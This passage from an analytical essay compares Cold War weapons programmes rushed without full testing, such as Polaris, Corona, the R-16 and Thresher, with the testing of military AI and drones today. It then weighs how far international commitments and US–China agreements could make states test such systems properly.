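After Sputnik, the Navy brought forward the date for Polaris by about three years. The leader of the missile's payload studies recalled for the Naval Submarine League that the Navy's project office, its contractors and government agencies had already defined the system concept in three months of intensive work, after the physicist Edward Teller predicted that a much smaller warhead would be possible. To save time, builders took an attack submarine already under construction, cut it in two and added a section for 16 missiles. That boat, USS George Washington, left on the first Polaris patrol in November 1960.

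Polaris achieved its main purpose of putting missiles where a Soviet attack was unlikely to destroy them. Several early missiles failed over a test range, and engineers improved the next ones. Faults in the W47 warhead took longer to notice. Soviet leaders couldn't tell that many warheads might be duds, so the missiles could deter an attack even if they would have performed badly in a war. A weapon that has never been used can therefore have a serious defect that its record doesn't reveal.

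Corona, the satellite programme that later helped to correct American estimates of Soviet missiles, failed far more often. About a dozen flights went wrong between February 1959 and June 1960 because rockets failed, satellites entered the wrong orbit or none, film broke, or capsules went missing on the way back to Earth. In August 1960 a capsule finally returned with photographs of the Soviet Union.

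Corona launched roughly every six weeks during those failures, and each failure gave engineers something to correct. The programme lost money and equipment, but its satellites carried no crew. The alternative was the U-2, a piloted aircraft, and the Soviets did shoot one down. More caution before launch might have prevented some of the failures, but it might also have left American officials without photographs for longer.

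### When haste was tolerable

| Programme | Where it failed | How people found out | Repair | People at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-16 | On the launch pad, before a trial | Immediately | A new missile at the range in ten weeks, with changes to controls and procedures | Everyone near the pad |
| K-19 | In service | Immediately on board, but the public not until 1990 | New reactors | A crew of 139 |
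| W47 | In storage and on patrol | By sampling stored warheads | New primary and another nuclear test | None in peacetime |
| Thresher | In a sea trial | Immediately, though the cause is still in dispute | None for the ship; SUBSAFE for others | All 129 aboard |
| Corona | In trial flights | Within hours or days | Changes before the next launch | Nobody aboard |

Failures in trials are usually better than failures in service, because engineers are watching and no battle depends on the result. But people still died around the R-16 and aboard Thresher. Hurrying a trial is tolerable only if the participants would survive a failure. Draining the R-16's fuel before repairs would have protected its crew even if the missile was unreliable.

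How soon someone notices a failure also matters. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that war has a 2% chance of starting in any year. The chance that war comes before a fault is repaired is about 0.3% if engineers notice the fault at once and repair it in two months, but about 6% if it stays hidden for three years. Corona's managers could hardly overlook an empty capsule, but the W47's corrosion was harder to notice because it was inside a sealed weapon.

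The lessons of an accident also have to reach the people who could use them. The CIA knew about the R-16 explosion within months, but the first detailed public accounts appeared only in the late 1980s, according to Smithsonian Magazine. The investigation assigned no official blame, which may have made witnesses more willing to talk to investigators. But secrecy gave engineers outside the programme little chance to learn from the accident, and the secrecy around K-19 probably had the same effect.

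A failure is easier to accept if the damage is reversible. The Americans could replace a satellite in weeks, and a warhead primary took much longer, but neither government could reverse the deaths. Commanders can sometimes make a hurried weapon's failures more reversible by restricting its use, as the Navy did with its depth limits.

These conditions apply to each part of a programme separately, so rushing may be reasonable for one part but not another. The Navy could reasonably rush the Polaris missile, because engineers could test it in repeated launches. Rushing the warhead's safety device was harder to justify, because the device had to work after years in storage and nobody could fire a large sample of warheads to check that it would.

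### Remembered disasters

These examples are a poor basis for estimating how often haste does harm. Historians study the R-16 and Thresher because people died, and Polaris and Corona because they succeeded. Few people remember hurried projects that governments quietly cancelled, or careful ones that finished a little late with somewhat disappointing results.

Suppose a government runs 200 hurried programmes and 50 slow ones, and 10% of each end in disaster, which is 20 hurried programmes and five slow ones. A historian who looked only at the disasters would find that 80% involved haste, even though haste made no difference. So many important Cold War weapons were urgent that a historian of the period could easily be misled in a similar way.

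Miller and colleagues examined every American warhead design that entered service after 1958, about 41 in all. Fifteen of them later needed nuclear tests to identify or resolve a problem. In each case, experts had thought the weapon was reliable and adequately tested.

By their figures, five of ten designs that entered service between 1961, when the test suspension ended, and 1964 developed problems that only further tests could resolve. Only three of the 11 newest designs in 1987 had needed such tests, and the laboratory knew that one of those three had an incomplete capability when it entered service. The older designs were developed partly without nuclear tests, so the difference is what one would expect if the lack of tests did harm. But the numbers are small enough that the difference could be due to chance. The later designers also knew more, and their weapons had less time to age.

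Long, thorough test programmes can also miss serious faults if they leave out a crucial realistic test. Los Alamos, the other American weapons laboratory, had tested the W80 warhead extensively and found no problems, even in non-nuclear tests at the lowest temperature it was meant to withstand. But just before deployment, a nuclear test at that temperature produced only a small fraction of the expected explosion.

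### From corroded warheads to copied software

Corrosion affected only some W47 warheads, but an error in an AI program is present in every copy from the start. Separate designs can also share a fault. Miller and colleagues report that seven kinds of warhead turned out to be unexpectedly sensitive to radioactive ageing.

Suppose a commander sends 100 drones, each with a 10% chance of failure. If the failures are independent, about 90 drones will work, and it is practically impossible for all of them to fail. If the 10% is instead the chance that the enemy's camouflage triggers an error common to all the drones, the average is still 90, but there is a 10% chance that none will work, and a commander who planned on losing ten would not be prepared for that.

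Identical copies have an advantage, however. If someone records one drone making the error, engineers know that all the others are vulnerable, whereas the Navy had to sample warheads to estimate how many were duds. Engineers can also rerun the same input on a computer, which nobody could do with Thresher, and people still argue about why it sank.

Testing software also costs much less. The United States usually conducted fewer than ten nuclear tests of each warhead design over its whole life. Even ten tests without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate was below about 26%. AI developers can run far more simulated trials than that, so the Cold War excuse that more trials were impossible or ruinously expensive is weaker for software, except for outdoor trials with real crews.

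Software can be fixed by update, which is the best reason to tolerate more haste with it than with a submarine. A developer might correct a drone's program in days and send it to the whole fleet, provided the drones can receive it. Units can go back to the old version if the new one is worse, but an update cannot undo a strike on the wrong vehicle.

Updates also create new errors. When Livermore rebuilt the W68, another submarine warhead, it used a more stable explosive that it had tested years before, and it had to replace some other materials because the original suppliers had gone out of business. The rebuilt warhead produced a smaller explosion than expected, and by 1987 the laboratory still could not explain why. A retrained AI program can likewise lose an ability that its developers did not mean to change. Repeating old tests on every update will catch only the losses that those tests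 cover.

A drone carries no crew, so it is better suited to early trials than Thresher was, but people below or beside it may be in as much danger as the R-16's launch crew. A rushed drone tested over an empty range while engineers watch resembles Corona. A drone that chooses its own targets near civilians or friendly troops, with no one checking what it missed, combines the R-16's danger to bystanders with the W47's hidden faults.

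## Whether international commitments can protect testing

If Washington and Beijing could each trust the other to test its military AI, fear, which drove Cold War haste, would give them less reason to cut their own tests. Governments have made many statements on the subject since 2021, but nearly all are voluntary, and none lets one state check another's tests.

The closest thing to a binding duty to test weapons is Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to determine whether international law would forbid the use of a new weapon. Lawyers can hardly determine that for a drone that picks its own targets unless they know how often it picks the wrong ones. But the article does not mention testing, and states do not have to publish their reviews. China and Russia are parties to the protocol. The United States never ratified it, though it reviews its weapons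 as a matter of policy.

### The Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

The most specific promise to test is in the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States drafted and unveiled in February 2023. Under the ninth of the ten measures in the final version, states should subject the safety, security and effectiveness of military AI to "appropriate and rigorous testing and assurance" within well-defined uses and throughout each system's life. They should also make sure that the critical safety features of systems that keep learning in service have not deteriorated, for instance by monitoring them. Other measures cover records that a state's own defence staff can audit and the ability to switch off a system that misbehaves.

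The declaration is not legally binding, as the Lieber Institute's commentary of the same name (2023) explains. It had 32 endorsers on 1 November 2023, 54 by March 2024 (Akin Gump, *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI*, 2024) and close to 60 by October 2024 (DefenseScoop, 2024). Amber Wang of the *South China Morning Post* noted that China was not on the early list, and Russia has not endorsed the declaration either.

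The word "appropriate" lets each state decide how much testing is enough. One programme manager could consider 30 trials appropriate and another 3,000. Endorsers promised to release "appropriate information" about how they carry out the measures, so they also decide how much to reveal.

A second set of promises comes from the three summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started. At the first, in The Hague, governments endorsed the *REAIM Call to Action* (2023). It recognises that adopting AI late may put a military at a disadvantage, and that adopting it without sufficient research, testing and assurance may cause inadvertent harm. The American and Chinese governments both accepted this statement, which covers both sides of the present dispute, but they did not promise to run any tests. GCSP's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military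 Domain by the REAIM Summit* (2023) counts 57 endorsing states, including every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia.

In the *REAIM Blueprint for Action* (2024), agreed in Seoul, governments committed to further discussion of measures such as rigorous test protocols. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024) counted 61 supporting states. Lee reported in *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out* that the supporters included the United States but not China.

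The *REAIM Pathways to Action* (2026), from a summit in A Coruña, Spain, is more practical. It invites states to write test requirements into their procurement processes and to link each system to the uses they have tested it for. A drone tested only in the desert would then not be cleared for use in a Baltic winter. It also recommends incident reporting and, where national security allows, sharing information about legal reviews and risk assessments.

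Only 35 of the 85 countries at the summit initially endorsed its joint declaration on military AI, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs now lists 45 endorsing countries in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), including Britain, France, Japan and South Korea, but not the United States, China or Russia. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, doubts that there will be another summit.

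| Text | What it contains on testing | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Rigorous testing and assurance throughout a system's life | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| REAIM, The Hague, 2023 | A warning against adoption without enough testing | Endorsed | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| REAIM, Seoul, 2024 | More discussion of test protocols | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
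| REAIM, A Coruña, 2026 | Test requirements in procurement | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

None of these texts is legally binding. The only one that both the United States and China have accepted is the vaguest, and Russia has accepted none.

### China's position paper and the UN votes

The *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications*, issued by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in December 2021, calls on countries to keep improving the reliability of AI and their capacity to assess its security. It also calls on them to keep weapons under human control, make sure that people can suspend them at any time, and "avoid the premature use of technologies that may cause serious consequences". The paper doesn't mention testing as such, and a position paper creates no obligation. American diplomats could still quote the line about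 premature use if the PLA fielded a weapon before it was ready.

Chinese officials also wrote that major powers should refrain from seeking "absolute military advantage", which suits China as the country that is behind. In a 2025 submission to the UN, *中国根据联大第 79/239(2024)号决议就人工智能军事应用机遇和挑战问题提交的文件*, they repeated this appeal and called for risk assessment and staff training.

UN General Assembly resolutions on military AI are recommendations and do not set test standards. The first on autonomous weapons, in 2023, mainly requested a report on states' views. The United States supported it, but in committee Russia voted against it and China abstained, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*.

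The United States then changed its position, voting for a resolution on military AI in 2024 and against a similar one in 2025, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The later resolution did little more than arrange informal talks in Geneva. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) records that it passed by 167 votes to five, with Russia also opposed and China neither opposing nor abstaining. The United States explained that it would reject any UN effort "to assert control over AI". Because this objection concerns the UN's role, the vote alone is weak evidence of how the Pentagon will test its weapons.

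### The Geneva weapons talks

States negotiate on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on arms such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2019 its members, including the United States, China and Russia, endorsed guiding principles, one of which was that risk assessments should be part of the design, development, testing and deployment of such weapons. That is probably the closest the three countries have come to a joint statement on testing, but it presupposes that states will test and does not specify how much.

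*Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) reports that before the convention's review conference in November 2026, government experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument but had not decided whether it should be binding. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed starting negotiations on rules. The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (The News International, 2026) reports that the United States, Russia and Israel oppose binding commitments, and that Russia's procedural objections forced several formal meetings to be cancelled.

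The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. The expert group has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity, because 163 states had supported negotiations in a UN committee the month before. Programmes that the Pentagon or the PLA starts now could reach units before the group finishes.

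### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The first official American–Chinese talks on AI risk, in Switzerland in 2024, went badly. The Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, then the American national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap.

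In November that year, Presidents Biden and Xi nevertheless agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026), retired General Jack Shanahan says years of quiet, unofficial talks made the agreement possible. The agreement covers only the decision to launch, so AI could still sort the radar data a president relies on. Neither government can inspect the other's launch procedures to confirm that a human decides.

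After Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting serious AI incidents. According to the Greek news site InfoCom, the White House did not say which incidents would justify using the channel, what each side would share, or when the channel would open. Military officials met separately in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. The Pentagon gave no details of any agreement.

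About a week later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the AI dialogue had begun. He expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to the Russian state agency Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He was referring to general-purpose models, but military software increasingly relies on them, so methods for finding their faults could help both armed forces. By early December, neither government appeared to have published any test methods from the dialogue.

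### Trials that nobody else can see

An AI trial may involve only a computer processing stored images, so satellites couldn't detect it. China could run trials in secret or report trials it never ran. The Pentagon could deceive China in the same way, although congressional staff and journalists would have a better chance of exposing the deception.

Inspectors could catch some false claims by repeating trials. Suppose the PLA said that a drone's program failed less than 1% of the time and let American inspectors choose 30 trials at random. A program that failed 10% of the time would have about a 4% chance of passing all 30. But the inspectors would learn what the drone can recognise and perhaps how to fool it. The PLA could also show them one version of the program and install another later.

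Cryptography offers a partial remedy. A computer can calculate a file's digital fingerprint, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file. A government could publish the fingerprint of a drone's test report while keeping the report secret. If the drone later caused an accident, the government could release the report, and anyone could confirm that it was the original. This would show that officials had not rewritten the report after the accident, but they could have invented the results in the first place.

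A promise is weak evidence of careful testing if a careless government could make it almost as easily as a careful one. Suppose American officials think China is 40% likely to test carefully, below the 50% that would make testing the better choice in the stag hunt. If a careful government would endorse a declaration 90% of the time and a careless one 80% of the time, China's endorsement raises the estimate only to about 43%. If China instead publishes its full test regulations and invites observers to a trial, which a careful government would do 60% of the time and a careless one 20%, the estimate rises from 40% to about 67%.

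### What states could safely share

| Measure | What a state would reveal | What a rival could check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test standards | Which trials a system needs before fielding, and how many | Whether visible trials fall far short | Officials can waive a standard in secret |
| Review procedures | Who approves a weapon, and who can grant a waiver | Little beyond the published text | Officials may not follow the procedure |
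| Incident notices | When and where a system went wrong | Incidents that both sides saw | A government may call an attack an accident |
| Limits on use | Where and how armed systems will operate | How the systems behave at sea or in the air | Software settings remain hidden |

The United States would give up little by sharing test standards, because it already publishes its manuals. The PLA could publish the full text of its 2022 regulations, or announce whether its drones must meet the voluntary Chinese standards of 2025. Either step would also give foreign analysts an official figure to compare with the trials they can see.

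In 2024, CNAS published test practices from a group of experts that included Chinese and American specialists. The group recommended that states publish parts of their test processes and consider common standards for investigating serious incidents. It also asked governments to consider which practices could go into a binding agreement. None of the participants could commit a government, but the new dialogue could start from their text.

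Incident notices are useful because a rival can mistake an accident for an attack. In March 2022, an Indian BrahMos missile flew into Pakistan. Nobody died, but CNAS's *Time to Act* (2023) describes fears that Pakistan would respond in kind. India publicly explained two days later that the launch was an accident, which would be far too late in a crisis between automated forces.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to require its major AI companies to report serious incidents to it. The two governments would then need to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. They would also need to require their military units to report such incidents. A government could say that one of its drones had strayed and that it had recalled the drone, without describing the fault. The other side would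 have more reason to believe the notice if it could see that similar drones had stopped flying.

Limits on how military AI is used are easiest to check when they concern observable behaviour. For example, a state could easily use radar to verify a pledge to keep armed drones five kilometres from its ships. It would be almost impossible to verify a pledge to keep a drone's autonomous mode switched off near those ships, because a drone under remote control may fly the same way.

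### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

American and Soviet naval officers faced a similar problem in the 1960s, when their ships and aircraft followed each other closely and sometimes pretended to attack. In May 1967, the American destroyer Walker collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. The two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972.

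The agreement required captains to follow the international rules for avoiding collisions. A ship watching the other navy had to stay far enough away to avoid the risk of a collision. Crews could not aim guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at passing ships, or shine searchlights on their bridges. Pilots could not simulate attacks on ships or perform aerobatics over them. Each side also had to give notice, normally three to five days ahead, of activities on the high seas that would endanger ships or aircraft.

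After an incident, the navies exchanged information through their attachés in Moscow and Washington, and delegations met every year to review the past year's incidents. Collisions and dangerous manoeuvres became less common but did not stop. In 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, in waters the Soviet Union claimed as its own. The agreement covered only the high seas, so the two sides disputed whether it applied.

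The agreement lasted partly because it did not limit the size of either fleet, so neither navy gave up much by obeying it. Both navies also wanted to protect their crews. A captain could see and photograph a violation, and naval officers could discuss it privately without a public quarrel between their governments. The agreement renewed itself every three years unless one side withdrew. Negotiators dropped the hardest issue, setting a fixed minimum distance between ships, when they could not agree on one.

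Similar rules could cover drones, and they would encourage testing even if nobody inspected the tests. Suppose a navy operates 50 unmanned boats, each of which meets a rival's ships 20 times a year. If a boat comes too close in 1% of those 1,000 encounters, the rival will see about ten violations a year. To expect no more than one a year, the navy needs a failure rate of 0.1% or less, and showing that with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. If the navy skipped those trials, it might not find out how unreliable its boats were until a rival complained.

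International commitments would protect only some kinds of testing. An unmanned boat that kept its distance perfectly in peacetime might still mistake a fishing boat for a warship in wartime.

Relations with China are also less steady than they were with the Soviet Union. The American and Soviet navies kept up their annual reviews after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, whereas Beijing cut off military talks in 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, had visited Taiwan. The talks have since resumed, and American and Chinese officers met in Hawaii in November 2025 to discuss typical naval and air encounters, according to a Reuters report carried by the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. The two countries could add drone encounters to these talks without a new treaty.

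### Promises that bind only the scrupulous

Sceptics argue that a promise to test would restrain the United States more than China, because American officials are more likely to get caught breaking it. This could happen in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, where skipping tests always yields one more point than running them. Suppose a country loses two points if it is caught breaking its promise, and the chance of exposure is 60% in the United States and 5% in China. The expected penalty is then 1.2 points for the United States, which is more than the one point it gains by skipping tests, but only 0.1 for China. The United States therefore tests and China does not, so the United States gets 1 point instead of the 2 it would get if both skipped testing.

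The difference between the two countries is real, although the chances of exposure are invented. Some supporters of international commitments also doubt that promises alone are enough. *The REAIM “Blueprint for Action” Needs Skin in the Game* (RSIS, 2025) argues that the Seoul text will achieve little unless governments commit resources to it. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most the present relationship allows.

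The reply to the sceptics is that their calculation leaves out accidents, failures in battle and enemy deception. If these risks make testing worthwhile whatever China does, the United States loses nothing by promising to test.

If testing benefits the country that does it, a sensible government will test without a promise, so that benefit is a stronger reason to test than to negotiate. An agreement can still help if officials misjudge their own interests under pressure, or if each side would test but doubts that the other will. Sceptics have the better argument against unverifiable promises to give up a real advantage. Their argument is weaker against sharing test standards or reporting accidents, which has few drawbacks even if China does neither.

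### Commitments that could change a purchase

The Political Declaration would probably not stop a Pentagon official from buying a poorly tested drone. The official could call a few trials appropriate testing, and the Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement not set by law. The nuclear statement would rule out a system that could order a launch by itself, but neither government has announced plans to buy one.

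The incident channel could have a modest effect on testing. Officials who may have to explain a drone's behaviour to Beijing within minutes would have a reason to require a reliable way to recall the drone and a recorder that logs the drone's sensor data and actions. Those features would also help testers.

If the 45 countries that endorsed the A Coruña text put its test requirements into their purchase contracts, American companies that wanted to sell to Britain or Japan might have to produce evidence that the Pentagon had not demanded. The same requirements would matter much more in American contracts, because a unit that wanted to use a drone in new conditions would have to wait for new tests.

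A binding agreement from the Geneva talks could go further. The Red Cross wants it to prohibit autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably, and a supplier could hardly show that a weapon was predictable without testing it in many conditions. If the United States ratified such an agreement and Congress wrote the rule into law, the board could no longer waive it. But the United States opposes binding rules, and the expert group has until 2028 to make its recommendations.

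Rules for encounters between drones and foreign forces could affect contracts sooner, since the two militaries already meet to discuss naval and air safety. A contract for unmanned boats could specify a minimum distance from foreign warships, a signal that identifies each boat as unmanned, and a maximum rate of violations. The supplier would have to show before delivery that the boats met all three requirements, and Chinese crews would see how well the boats followed them in service.
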